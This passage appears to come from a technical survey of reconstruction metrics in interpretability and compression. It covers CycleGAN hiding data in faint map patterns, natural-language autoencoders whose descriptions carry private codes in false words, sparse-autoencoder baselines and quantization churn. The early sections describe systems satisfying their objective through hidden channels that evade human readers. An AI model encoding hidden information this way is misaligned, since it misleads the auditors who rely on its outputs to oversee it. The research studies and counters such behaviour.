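In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained this system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. The rebuilt photographs were suspiciously accurate. In one, a white roof had its original pattern of black dots, although the map showed that area as plain grey. A single map fits many photographs with different roofs and trees, so *G* could not have recovered the positions of the dots from an ordinary map.

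They looked for the missing information in the map itself. Increasing the local contrast revealed a fine pattern in areas that had looked uniform. Adding random noise of only three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, did nearly the maximum damage to the rebuilt photograph, and JPEG compression destroyed it too. Smoother disturbances, spread over neighbouring pixels, did little harm. *G* therefore relied mostly on the fine pattern, and much less on the map a person would see.

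Such a pattern can hold a lot of data. Suppose an encoder makes each colour value in a 256-by-256-pixel map even to record a 0 and odd to record a 1. It can then hide 196,608 bits, or about 25 kilobytes, which is enough for a good compressed photograph. On average, half the values change by one level, so the altered map has an MSE of 0.5 and a PSNR of 51 dB.

The decoder had also adapted to the code. Chu and colleagues could make *G* produce any photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to almost any map, and the pattern could be fainter as training went on. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects many cases in which a system similarly satisfies its stated objective without doing the intended task.

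Later work showed that a translation can be wrong even when the cycle loss is low. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, had CycleGAN turn video-game scenes into label maps, with one colour for each category of object. The model labelled one car as building and tree, yet rebuilt the car perfectly. To measure the hidden signal, they replaced every colour in the label map with the nearest one in the official palette, which removes faint patterns, and then rebuilt the scene. This raised the reconstruction error by 27.4 on their scale. When they added noise to the label maps during training, the increase was 9.2, and average labelling accuracy rose from 22.6% to 24.0%.

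They also used an early independent evaluator, a network that labelled the objects in the generated scenes. The noise-trained system scored slightly better on this evaluator too.

In *StegoGAN*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trace the hiding to content that appears in only one of the two kinds of picture. Town names, for example, appear on maps but not in satellite pictures, yet CycleGAN could restore the right names from satellite pictures that looked normal. Blur, compression or noise can remove the hidden signal, but the decoder then has no other source for the names. Wu and colleagues instead send the unmatched content to the decoder through a separate, explicit channel. Missing counterparts are not the whole explanation, because Bashkirova and colleagues also found hidden signals when a network turned one actor into another against the same background, where each picture has an exact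 counterpart.

### Flipping the claims in a description

Text has no room for faint patterns, but an encoder can still choose its words. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which words matter to the reconstructor in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The score was

$$\tilde r=\frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-c}{1-c}$$

where *h* is the activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and *c* is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that do not belong together. A score of 0 is therefore chance and 1 is perfect. The NLA scored 0.84 on ordinary web text.

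Dingeto then had a language model change one specific claim at a time, leaving the rest of the description alone, and rebuilt the activation from the edited text. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. When another language model made the edits, it often rewrote surrounding words too, which made about seven times as many claims appear to matter.

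The 2% is a lower bound because the test misses some real dependence. In a control, Dingeto used the reconstruction score to identify a topic known to be present in the activation, and this worked only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, though the control used a different procedure. A description may also mention the same fact several times, so the reconstructor can still use the other mentions when one is changed.

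Anthropic's deletion test is compatible with this result because it compared noisy averages, while Dingeto counted individual claims above a threshold. Šekrst and Geld read the deletion test as a sign that the reconstructor responds to closeness in subject, not to truth as such.

The low share does not by itself indicate a private code. Dingeto fitted probes, simple classifiers that read information directly from activations. After correction for guessing, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18%. Most of the details were missing from the activation, or at least a simple classifier could not read them. The verbalizer could get a good score by conveying the subject and making up the rest.

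### Wrong words that the decoder relies on

To test whether private codes form, Dingeto trained a small language model on 120,000 artificial stories whose facts were known. Each story followed a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto read the activation after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending, so it could not contain either of those. Dingeto then trained an NLA to describe these activations.

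In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The description scored 0.94 but got everything except the name wrong:

| Claim | Truth | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on three false words, "market", "mirror" and "paint", and hardly at all on the correct name. "Paint" could not have described what Mia was doing, because the model had not yet read that part of the story. The word instead carried some other information about the activation from the verbalizer to the reconstructor.

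Codes like this developed in all five standard training runs, three on these stories and two on stories about a marketplace. In the affected parts of the descriptions, the share of claims that the reconstructor relied on exceeded the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's descriptions. Changing a word that carried a code lowered the score noticeably in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with the independent one. The independent reconstructor still depended on true claims, whereas one that was simply worse should have responded less to those too. Another independent reconstructor, trained on differently worded descriptions, gave results within about five percentage points of these. The codes were therefore specific to the verbalizer and the reconstructor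 trained with it.

### Why paraphrasing found little

Anthropic had looked for private codes in its own NLAs and found little evidence of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and measured the FVE again. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences, or removing contradictions, lowered the FVE much more, but these changes also removed information.

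Dingeto ran similar tests on the released Qwen system:

| Change to the description | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle all words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

The paraphrase results agree with Anthropic's. Shuffling every word did far more damage than reordering bullet points, but it also destroyed the meaning of each sentence. Neither set of results suggests that these larger systems depend on a code in punctuation, spelling or exact wording.

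However, a paraphrase test could easily miss the codes in the artificial stories. If "market" becomes "bazaar", or *marché* in French, the description still makes the same false claim, and a reconstructor that works in both languages can still use it. An NLA that consistently wrote "dog" for "cat" could pass the test for the same reason. Replacing the reconstructor would test for such a code more directly. Dingeto did this with the artificial stories, but Anthropic's tests changed only the text.

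The artificial setting also made codes more likely. The verbalizer first learned from descriptions of whole stories, so it filled in an activity and an ending even though the activation could not contain them. With eight possible words for each, its two choices could encode six bits about something else, and the description would be no less accurate than if it had guessed. Anthropic's starting summaries covered only text that the target model had already read, and a penalty kept the verbalizer close to their style. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think hidden coding would probably emerge with enough training.

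Dingeto found a possible intermediate case in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. An NLA for this model named words that had supposedly just occurred. Only 6% of those words had just occurred, but changing a word lowered the score by more than 0.02 in 48% of cases. This resembles the pattern in the stories, although the descriptions again followed a fixed template.

An encoder can also help its decoder with accurate text that explains little. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer the activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its descriptions contained verbatim quotations averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. The reconstructor can work out much of the activation from such a quotation, while a person learns only what was in the text. Audit scores did not drop noticeably, so Bazzani and Mossing do not consider this a major problem yet.

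### Training the model to stay readable

Dingeto first tried to improve the verbalizer by rewarding claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, but the flip test showed no improvement. In another attempt, Dingeto trained the target model to make its activations more like their reconstructions. This erased details that a probe could previously read, while the model's perplexity stayed the same.

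The method that worked, called RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen content readable. It adds small linear predictors, or heads, that read an activation and predict known facts about the text, such as the place in a story. The model and the heads then learn together:

$$\text{loss}=\text{language-modelling loss}+w\times\text{head loss}$$

The weight *w* determines how much readability counts. The heads read the activation directly, without an intermediate description in which a code could form. They could still adapt to the model in some other way, so Dingeto measured readability only with new probes fitted after training.

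In the artificial stories, new probes recovered the chosen content perfectly, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. A newly trained NLA now described Mia in the forest with a compass, and changing any of these claims lowered its score by about a third. No codes appeared in five runs. In a smaller test, making only one of the facts readable also prevented codes everywhere else in the description. Dingeto had not expected this result and could not explain it.

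Dingeto trained Pythia-160M to keep track of which of 64 common content words had occurred recently. New probes distinguished the words that had occurred recently from those that hadn't with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. (AUC measures how well a score ranks true cases above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The loss rose by 0.010 nats, about 1% in perplexity, which was within the margin of error. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 15% to 22% in perplexity.

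The descriptions improved less than the probes did. The share of named words that had occurred rose from 6% to 44%, so most were still wrong, and the reconstructor still relied on some of the false ones. An auditor who wants to know whether one of the chosen words is present should therefore use a probe. Someone can edit a description to include a false claim with almost no loss in its reconstruction score, but a probe on content that RECAP made readable still detects most such claims.

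The heads can also reach a low loss without making anything readable. In the first attempt with 512 words, most words were absent from any given passage, so the heads reached a low loss by always predicting "absent". New probes exposed the failure, and giving more weight to the rare words corrected it.

RECAP cannot be added to a model whose weights are already fixed, and its effect fades when training continues without the heads. After 250 such steps, the AUC for the chosen words had fallen from about 0.99 to 0.84. Using the heads at every tenth step preserved more of the benefit. Words that Dingeto had not chosen became no easier to check, so the method does little to help an auditor find a motive that nobody labeled in advance.

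Information that a probe can read from a model's activations also may not affect what the model does. When Dingeto replaced the activation at the point where the probes read it, the model's behaviour barely changed. A probe can confirm that a model stores a fact, but showing that the model uses it requires a different test.

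## Sparse autoencoders and the random baseline

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, whereas an NLA uses English text. Each entry is a direction, a list of numbers the same length as the activation. Researchers hope each entry stands for a single concept, so that the entries in the sum show which concepts a model is using.

The dictionary is large because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. This can work if only a few concepts are present at a time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Their dictionaries had 73,728 entries, with typically 80 to 320 active at once.

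An autoencoder with a code this long could simply copy its input, so the training has to limit how much of the code it uses. The standard version does this with a penalty:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j z_j d_j,\qquad \text{loss}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|\Big]$$

Here *x* is the activation, *d*ⱼ is a dictionary entry, *z*ⱼ is how strongly that entry is active, *b* is a constant, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes activity. The encoder computes the *z* values from *x*.

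The penalty also shrinks the values of active entries and removes weak concepts. If the entries have length 1 and are at right angles, a concept present with strength *a* gets the value *a* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and a strength of 0.08 becomes 0. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design that avoids this shrinkage by computing separately which entries are active and how strongly. Other designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active entries directly.

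A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct an activation perfectly without identifying the right concepts. Suppose a model represents "red" and "square" as two directions at right angles, and the training text mostly mentions red squares. Separate entries for the two concepts reconstruct the activation for a red square perfectly with a penalty of 2λ, but a single "red square" entry does the same with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The combined entry therefore gives a lower loss, even if the model uses the two concepts separately.

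### Putting the rebuilt activation back

Because squared error ignores how strongly the model responds to each direction, developers also run the model with the rebuilt activation in place of the original and measure how well it predicts text. They usually report the result as

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_0-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0-L}$$

where *L* is the model's normal loss, *L* with the subscript SAE is its loss with rebuilt activations, and *L*₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation.

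Suppose the loss is 2.0 nats for the original model, 2.2 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and 12.0 with the activations replaced by zeros. The loss recovered is 98%, even though the model's perplexity has risen by 22%. The score is so high because the model predicts text extremely badly when its activations are zeros.

Loss recovered tracks the model's behaviour more closely than squared error does, but it is still an average over ordinary text. It also tests only the sum of the entries, so the "red square" dictionary would recover 100% of the loss.

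### Recovering concepts known in advance

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 random directions. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

When all directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoders reached an FVE of about 0.67 but found almost none of the directions. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries for every activation, found 99.9%. The directions could therefore be recovered from the data, but the other three autoencoders had learned different dictionaries that also rebuilt the data fairly well.

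In a more realistic version of the experiment, some directions were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAEs reached an FVE of about 0.71. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. With Korznikov and colleagues' probabilities, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activity, so an SAE can get much of its score by learning only those. Squared error gives little weight to a rare concept such as deception, even though an auditor may care about it most.

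### Freezing parts of the dictionary

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore fixed parts of an SAE at random values, trained the rest, and checked whether its scores dropped. They made three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary entries keep their random directions, and the SAE learns only when to use them.
- With a frozen encoder, the patterns that activate each entry are random, apart from a learned threshold, and the SAE learns the directions.
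- With a soft-frozen decoder, each entry can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The researchers scored reconstruction, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. To test interpretability, they had one language model describe what activates an entry and a second use that description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. In sparse probing, a simple classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most useful entry. In causal editing, changing entries had to alter one fact and leave others alone, for example so that the model placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken there.

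The table gives averages over three runs for one common SAE design, BatchTopK, at one layer of Gemma-2-2B with about 160 active entries.

| Version | FVE | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that current measures can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts.

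"Match" overstates how well frozen SAEs reconstruct compared with fully trained ones. The comparison of 0.79 with 0.85 uses the soft-frozen version, and the two fully frozen versions did much worse. Across all models and layers, full training gave a significantly better fraction of variance explained (FVE) in all 30 comparisons, but better sparse probing in only 21 and better causal editing in only 20. Reconstruction therefore separated trained from frozen SAEs most reliably.

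The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds, because its entries can still learn a good deal. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept, with a typical cosine of 0.02. An entry that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with the concept. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces that to about 0.3. The tighter limit lowered the FVE to 0.69, but causal editing fell only to 0.68 and sparse probing to 0.64, which supports the main conclusion about these two measures.

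Another problem is that the causal editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE had failed completely, with an FVE of 0 and sparse probing at chance, yet it scored 0.49 on editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.53. Scores this close to 0.5 are weak evidence about either SAE.

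### A network that has learned nothing

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used a baseline that randomised the model under study instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, for about 910,000 CT and MRI images. They trained the baseline SAEs in the same way on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. They then tested how well a classifier could recognise anatomy from each SAE's entries.

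| Image model | FVE (reported as R²) | AUC from the SAE's entries | AUC from the original features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | up to about 0.82 | 0.907 |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | up to about 0.85 | 0.912 |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 | – |

Each range covers 32 SAE configurations. The best reconstruction of the random network's outputs was more accurate than any reconstruction of DINOv3's, but that SAE's entries were far less useful for recognising anatomy. The SAE copied the random network's outputs accurately, but those outputs contained little usable information about anatomy. A high FVE therefore cannot show that the copied data are meaningful.

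The two trained models were also in the wrong order. DINOv3 had lower FVE than BiomedParse throughout, but a slightly higher best AUC.

Wesp and colleagues also scored whether the images that most activate an entry show the same organs. The random network scored 0.04 to 0.20, which is below all of DINOv3's scores (0.36 and up) but overlaps with BiomedParse's range of 0.04 to 0.39. Wesp and colleagues nevertheless report that the random network fell well below both trained models.

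### Choosing between trained systems

Developers more often have to choose between several trained SAEs than between a trained one and a random one. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) trained 48 crosscoders, which are SAEs that share one dictionary between two models. The models were Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it trained to call external tools.

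Replacing the second model's activations with reconstructions made it choose the right tool more often in all 48 cases, raising its accuracy from 19% to an average of 50%. The correlation between the MSE and this gain was +0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to +0.36). If lower error led to better tool use, the correlation would be clearly negative. Each score comes from 100 prompts, which could add about 5 percentage points of noise. The gains varied by 9.7 points, so noise alone probably does not hide a strong relationship.

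The improvement is odd, since a perfect copy would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the crosscoder removes irrelevant parts of the activation. It may also have pushed activations towards tool use, since half of its training examples came from tool-use data. The untrained base model never chose the right tool with its original activations, but did so 6.8% of the time with rebuilt ones.

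Interpretability scores do not rank SAEs much better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each one's interpretability score with its usefulness for steering. To measure steering, they amplified an entry and had a language model judge whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

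The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298. If there are no ties, this means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active entries and slightly negative for those with 520. When Wang and colleagues selected the entries that most changed the model's next-word predictions, steering improved considerably and the overall correlation fell to about zero.

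### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test, in which they tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the detector's training data. They expected a detector built from a few SAE entries to generalise well because it would rely on real concepts instead of accidental patterns.

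A linear probe on the activations had an AUC above 0.999, even on the new tricks. A detector using a single SAE entry couldn't fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones.

They also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations to find out what the SAE had discarded. These probes performed worse than probes on the original activations, by 0.0018 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on the new ones, about 27 times as much. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have concluded that the reconstruction preserved almost everything relevant.

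In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with simpler methods under difficult conditions and found no consistent advantage for the SAE probes. An accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, says that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks researchers care about, even though newer SAE designs have lowered it.

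The Google DeepMind team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), it wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress through reconstruction and sparsity. The team had found designs that scored better on loss recovered, but it did not know how to interpret the improvement or how much error was acceptable. It now recommends judging methods by their performance on concrete tasks and trying the simplest method first.

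The team continued to work on SAEs, and in the same month released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe the release as a response to a surge of research using SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviours.

### How reliable are the replacement benchmarks?

SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE tests, was meant to provide better measures than reconstruction loss. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of its measures by repeating tests on the same SAE, tracking scores during training, and comparing scores with true quality on artificial data.

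Two of the tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), failed. SCR measures whether deleting entries can remove an unwanted association from a classifier, such as one between profession and gender. TPP measures whether deleting entries makes a classifier worse at recognizing one category without making it worse at recognizing others. Under some settings, both scores fell as training continued, as though an untrained SAE were better. On artificial data, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

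Sparse probing did better. On artificial data, its scores rose with true quality, and the rank correlations were 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that the dictionary should cover. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. But on some tasks, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 despite wide differences in true quality.

Chanin also trained four variants of one design three times each. On several tests, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those were reconstruction measures. MSE separated the SAEs more cleanly than any other test.

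Chanin's audit found that two single results from the original sparse probing test had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The fully trained SAE beat the one with a frozen decoder by only 0.029, and Korznikov and colleagues did not find that difference significant even with three runs. The two SAEs may be equally good at isolating concepts, or the test may be too coarse to tell them apart.

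Interpretability scores also test only whether a description fits the texts that activate an entry, so they can miss that a "harmful request" entry may fail to activate for many harmful requests. One cause is absorption, in which the sparsity limit makes a broad "mathematics" entry less likely to activate for a text that an "algebra" entry already accounts for.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts similar to those that activate a dictionary entry. Of 1,347 entries with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts. But the researchers had already excluded nearly four-fifths of the sampled entries, mostly because they were too rare or did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Sensitivity, the share of new texts that activate an entry, also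 fell as dictionaries grew, although larger dictionaries usually improve both reconstruction and interpretability scores.

Averaging interpretability over entries can hide further problems. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme SAE in which most entries each detect one specific pair of words, while a few unreadable entries do all the remaining reconstruction. Its average interpretability would be excellent, even though the unreadable entries matter most. They recommend giving more weight to entries that are active more often.

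Better measures may be possible where people have labelled the concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares SAE entries for image models with labels from two photograph collections. Its own matching scores and a measure called TAPAScore clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones and from random activations, while the other measures it tested did not. Labelled concepts are much harder to obtain when an auditor does not yet know what to look for.

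### The case for SAEs

Reconstruction remains a necessary check for a tool meant to describe a whole activation. An SAE with an FVE of 0.57 leaves out 43% of the variance, and its entries cannot explain that missing part. Measuring reconstruction also takes little compute and is repeatable, and it revealed that an SAE on Llama-3-8B had failed completely even though it scored 0.49 on causal editing.

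Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a discussion of the DeepMind results that sparse probing is an unfair test of SAEs, because even a perfect dictionary might not give detectors that generalise much better than a linear probe. Smith and colleagues themselves suggest that this might be because a harmful request is not a simple combination of a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that the probing result was only one of several failures, and that a large gap between SAEs and linear probes still counts against SAEs.

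SAEs have been more successful at finding things nobody was looking for. While preparing their detector, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the most useful entries responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by checking punctuation. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar faults in data, so an SAE may not be necessary for finding them.

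In the medical study, ten SAE entries per image kept 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUC, giving an AUC of about 0.80. Random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would keep 55%, so the percentage makes the result look better than it is. Still, ten readable entries instead of 1,536 numbers could help a doctor who wants to check a model's reasoning.

Marks thinks most of the value of SAEs lies in a different use, removing an unwanted concept when no labelled data isolate it. In earlier work, he and others trained a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender were linked. People then read the descriptions of the SAE entries it used and removed those related to gender. It later turned out that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the experiment less impressive, but he expects SAEs to have an advantage where such a simple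 deletion isn't possible.

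## Compressed language models with unchanged scores and changed answers

Developers also reconstruct activations when they quantize language models, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to make the models cheaper to run. They try to keep every layer's output close to what it was so that the smaller model behaves like the original.

### Storing weights with fewer bits

A language model usually stores each weight in 16 bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so quantization software divides the weights into blocks, gives each block a common scale, and rounds each weight to one of 16 steps on that scale. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, list a 27-billion-weight model that takes up 54 GB at 16 bits and 17 GB in a popular 4-bit format. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, explain that developers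 usually quantize a finished model because building quantization into training is expensive and requires access to the training pipeline.

The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest step. GPTQ, a widely used alternative, runs a set of calibration texts through the model and chooses the rounded weights *Ŵ* to keep this error small:

$$\lVert WX-\hat WX\rVert^2$$

Here *W* is a layer's original weights and *X* is its inputs on the calibration texts. Suppose a layer has two inputs, both equal to 1, and gives each a weight of 0.34, so its output is 0.68. If the compressed weights can only be 0.3 or 0.4, rounding each to the nearest value gives an output of 0.6. Rounding one down and the other up gives 0.7, which is closer to the original output, even though the weight rounded up has moved further from its original value.

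Developers want accurate layer outputs so that the compressed model behaves like the original on any text a user might enter. They usually check this by comparing two averages, perplexity and accuracy on standard tests, before and after compression. Squared errors in individual pixels can't cancel out, but a newly correct answer offsets a newly wrong one, so accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change.

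Unlike the receiver of a radio link, developers also still have the original model, so they can ask the original and compressed models the same question and compare the answers.

### How gains and losses cancel

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly. After compression, it gets eight of those 70 wrong and eight of the other 30 right.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
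|---|---|---|
| Original right | 62 | 8 |
| Original wrong | 8 | 22 |

Both models score 70%, but 16 answers (16%) changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This percentage is the churn.

Rababah and colleagues prove that equal accuracy leaves a wide range of possible overlap. If both models have accuracy α, the share of questions that both get right can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\,2\alpha-1)\ \le\ \text{both right}\ \le\ \alpha$$

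If each model is 70% accurate, both could be right on as few as 40 of the 100 questions, which would make the churn 60%.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) proposed reporting how many answers change from right to wrong or wrong to right when a language model is compressed. They named these changes "flips". In their main comparison, six quantization schemes changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Flips exclude changes from one wrong option to another, which would have increased the count by 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

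Compression repairs about as many answers as it breaks. This seems odd because a multiple-choice question often has three wrong options and only one right one, so a random change should usually do harm. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. Models have smaller margins on questions they get wrong, so their wrong answers change more easily. Quantizing Llama2-70B to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and professional subjects, and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

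If that model started at 60% accuracy, it would lose 3 correct answers per 100 questions and change 5.3 wrong ones. If a third of those changed wrong answers became correct, it would gain 1.8. Accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, although nearly five answers per 100 would have switched between right and wrong. In practice, the gains and losses are usually even closer, because changed wrong answers become correct more than a third of the time.

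Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because it averages the log probabilities a model gives to the words of a text. A model that gives two successive words a probability of 0.5 each has a perplexity of 2. If compression changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.3125, the perplexity is still 2 because their product is still 0.25, but the model predicts the second word much worse.

Flips are not always a problem. A flip that corrects a wrong answer is an improvement, and Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the model's real task closely matches the test. But if a hospital checked the original model on its own cases and then installed the compressed version, equal accuracy on a public test would not show that the compressed model gives the same answers on those cases.

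### The public record of compressed models

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines how common this cancellation is by comparing published answers from original models and their compressed versions. Each of the 1,707 comparisons covers one model and its compressed version on one test or part of a test, and the models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 percentage points.

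| Source of the compressed models | Comparisons | Median churn | Median net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community versions of models from around 2023 | 1,398 | 13.7% | 2.6 points |
| Newer versions from one company | 309 | 4.8% | 0.9 points |

The newer versions changed only about a third as many answers, but the ratio of churn to net change stayed at about five.

This ratio depends partly on the size of the tests. On a test with 200 questions, a churn of 12% means 24 flips. If each flip were equally likely to go in either direction, the net change would average about four questions, a sixth of the churn. On a larger test, the net change from balanced flips would be a smaller share of the churn, so the ratio would be higher. The ratio therefore describes these comparisons, many of which used small tests, and a developer could not use it to estimate another model's churn.

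In 145 of the comparisons, the original and compressed models had exactly the same accuracy, yet in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. The median churn across all 145 was 7.2%. The most extreme case was a community-made GPTQ version of a 7-billion-parameter model, tested on 198 geography questions. Compression made 34 correct answers wrong and 34 wrong answers correct, so accuracy stayed at 42.9% even though more than a third of the answers had changed in correctness. Singh warns that an exact tie is more likely to occur by chance on such a small test and that this case is not typical.

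Some answers may have changed for reasons other than compression. Singh compared answers only where both models had received identical prompts, but included pairs of models that had been tested with different versions of the evaluation software.

### Calibration texts that change the winner

Singh compared GPTQ with AWQ, another 4-bit method, on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Both methods need calibration texts, so he drew five samples of 128 passages from the same collection of web pages and gave both methods the same samples. He then tested the compressed models on MMLU and on the school mathematics test GSM8K.

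In five of the eight, the better method depended on the sample he drew. The table shows GPTQ's lead over AWQ in percentage points for two of the five.

| Model and test | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | −1.6 | −2.7 | −4.7 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.6 | −2.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The MMLU result is stronger evidence. With 14,042 questions and a churn of about 18% between the two methods, random variation in the choice of questions would typically shift the difference by only about 0.4 points. The reversal in the fourth sample is therefore probably real. On GSM8K, with 1,000 questions, the typical shift would be 1.3 points, so the choice of questions could easily have caused the reversal. Two of the five reversals were on MMLU and three were on GSM8K.

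Averaging over the five samples made the ranking more stable, and in six of the eight combinations the method with the best average rarely changed when Singh resampled the results. A developer who compares the methods after a single calibration run may therefore pick the wrong one. The accuracy gap also leaves out more of the disagreement between two compressed versions than between a compressed version and the original. On GSM8K, the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 0.58 points on average, but only one was right on 17.7% of the questions.

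### Biased answers that change in both directions

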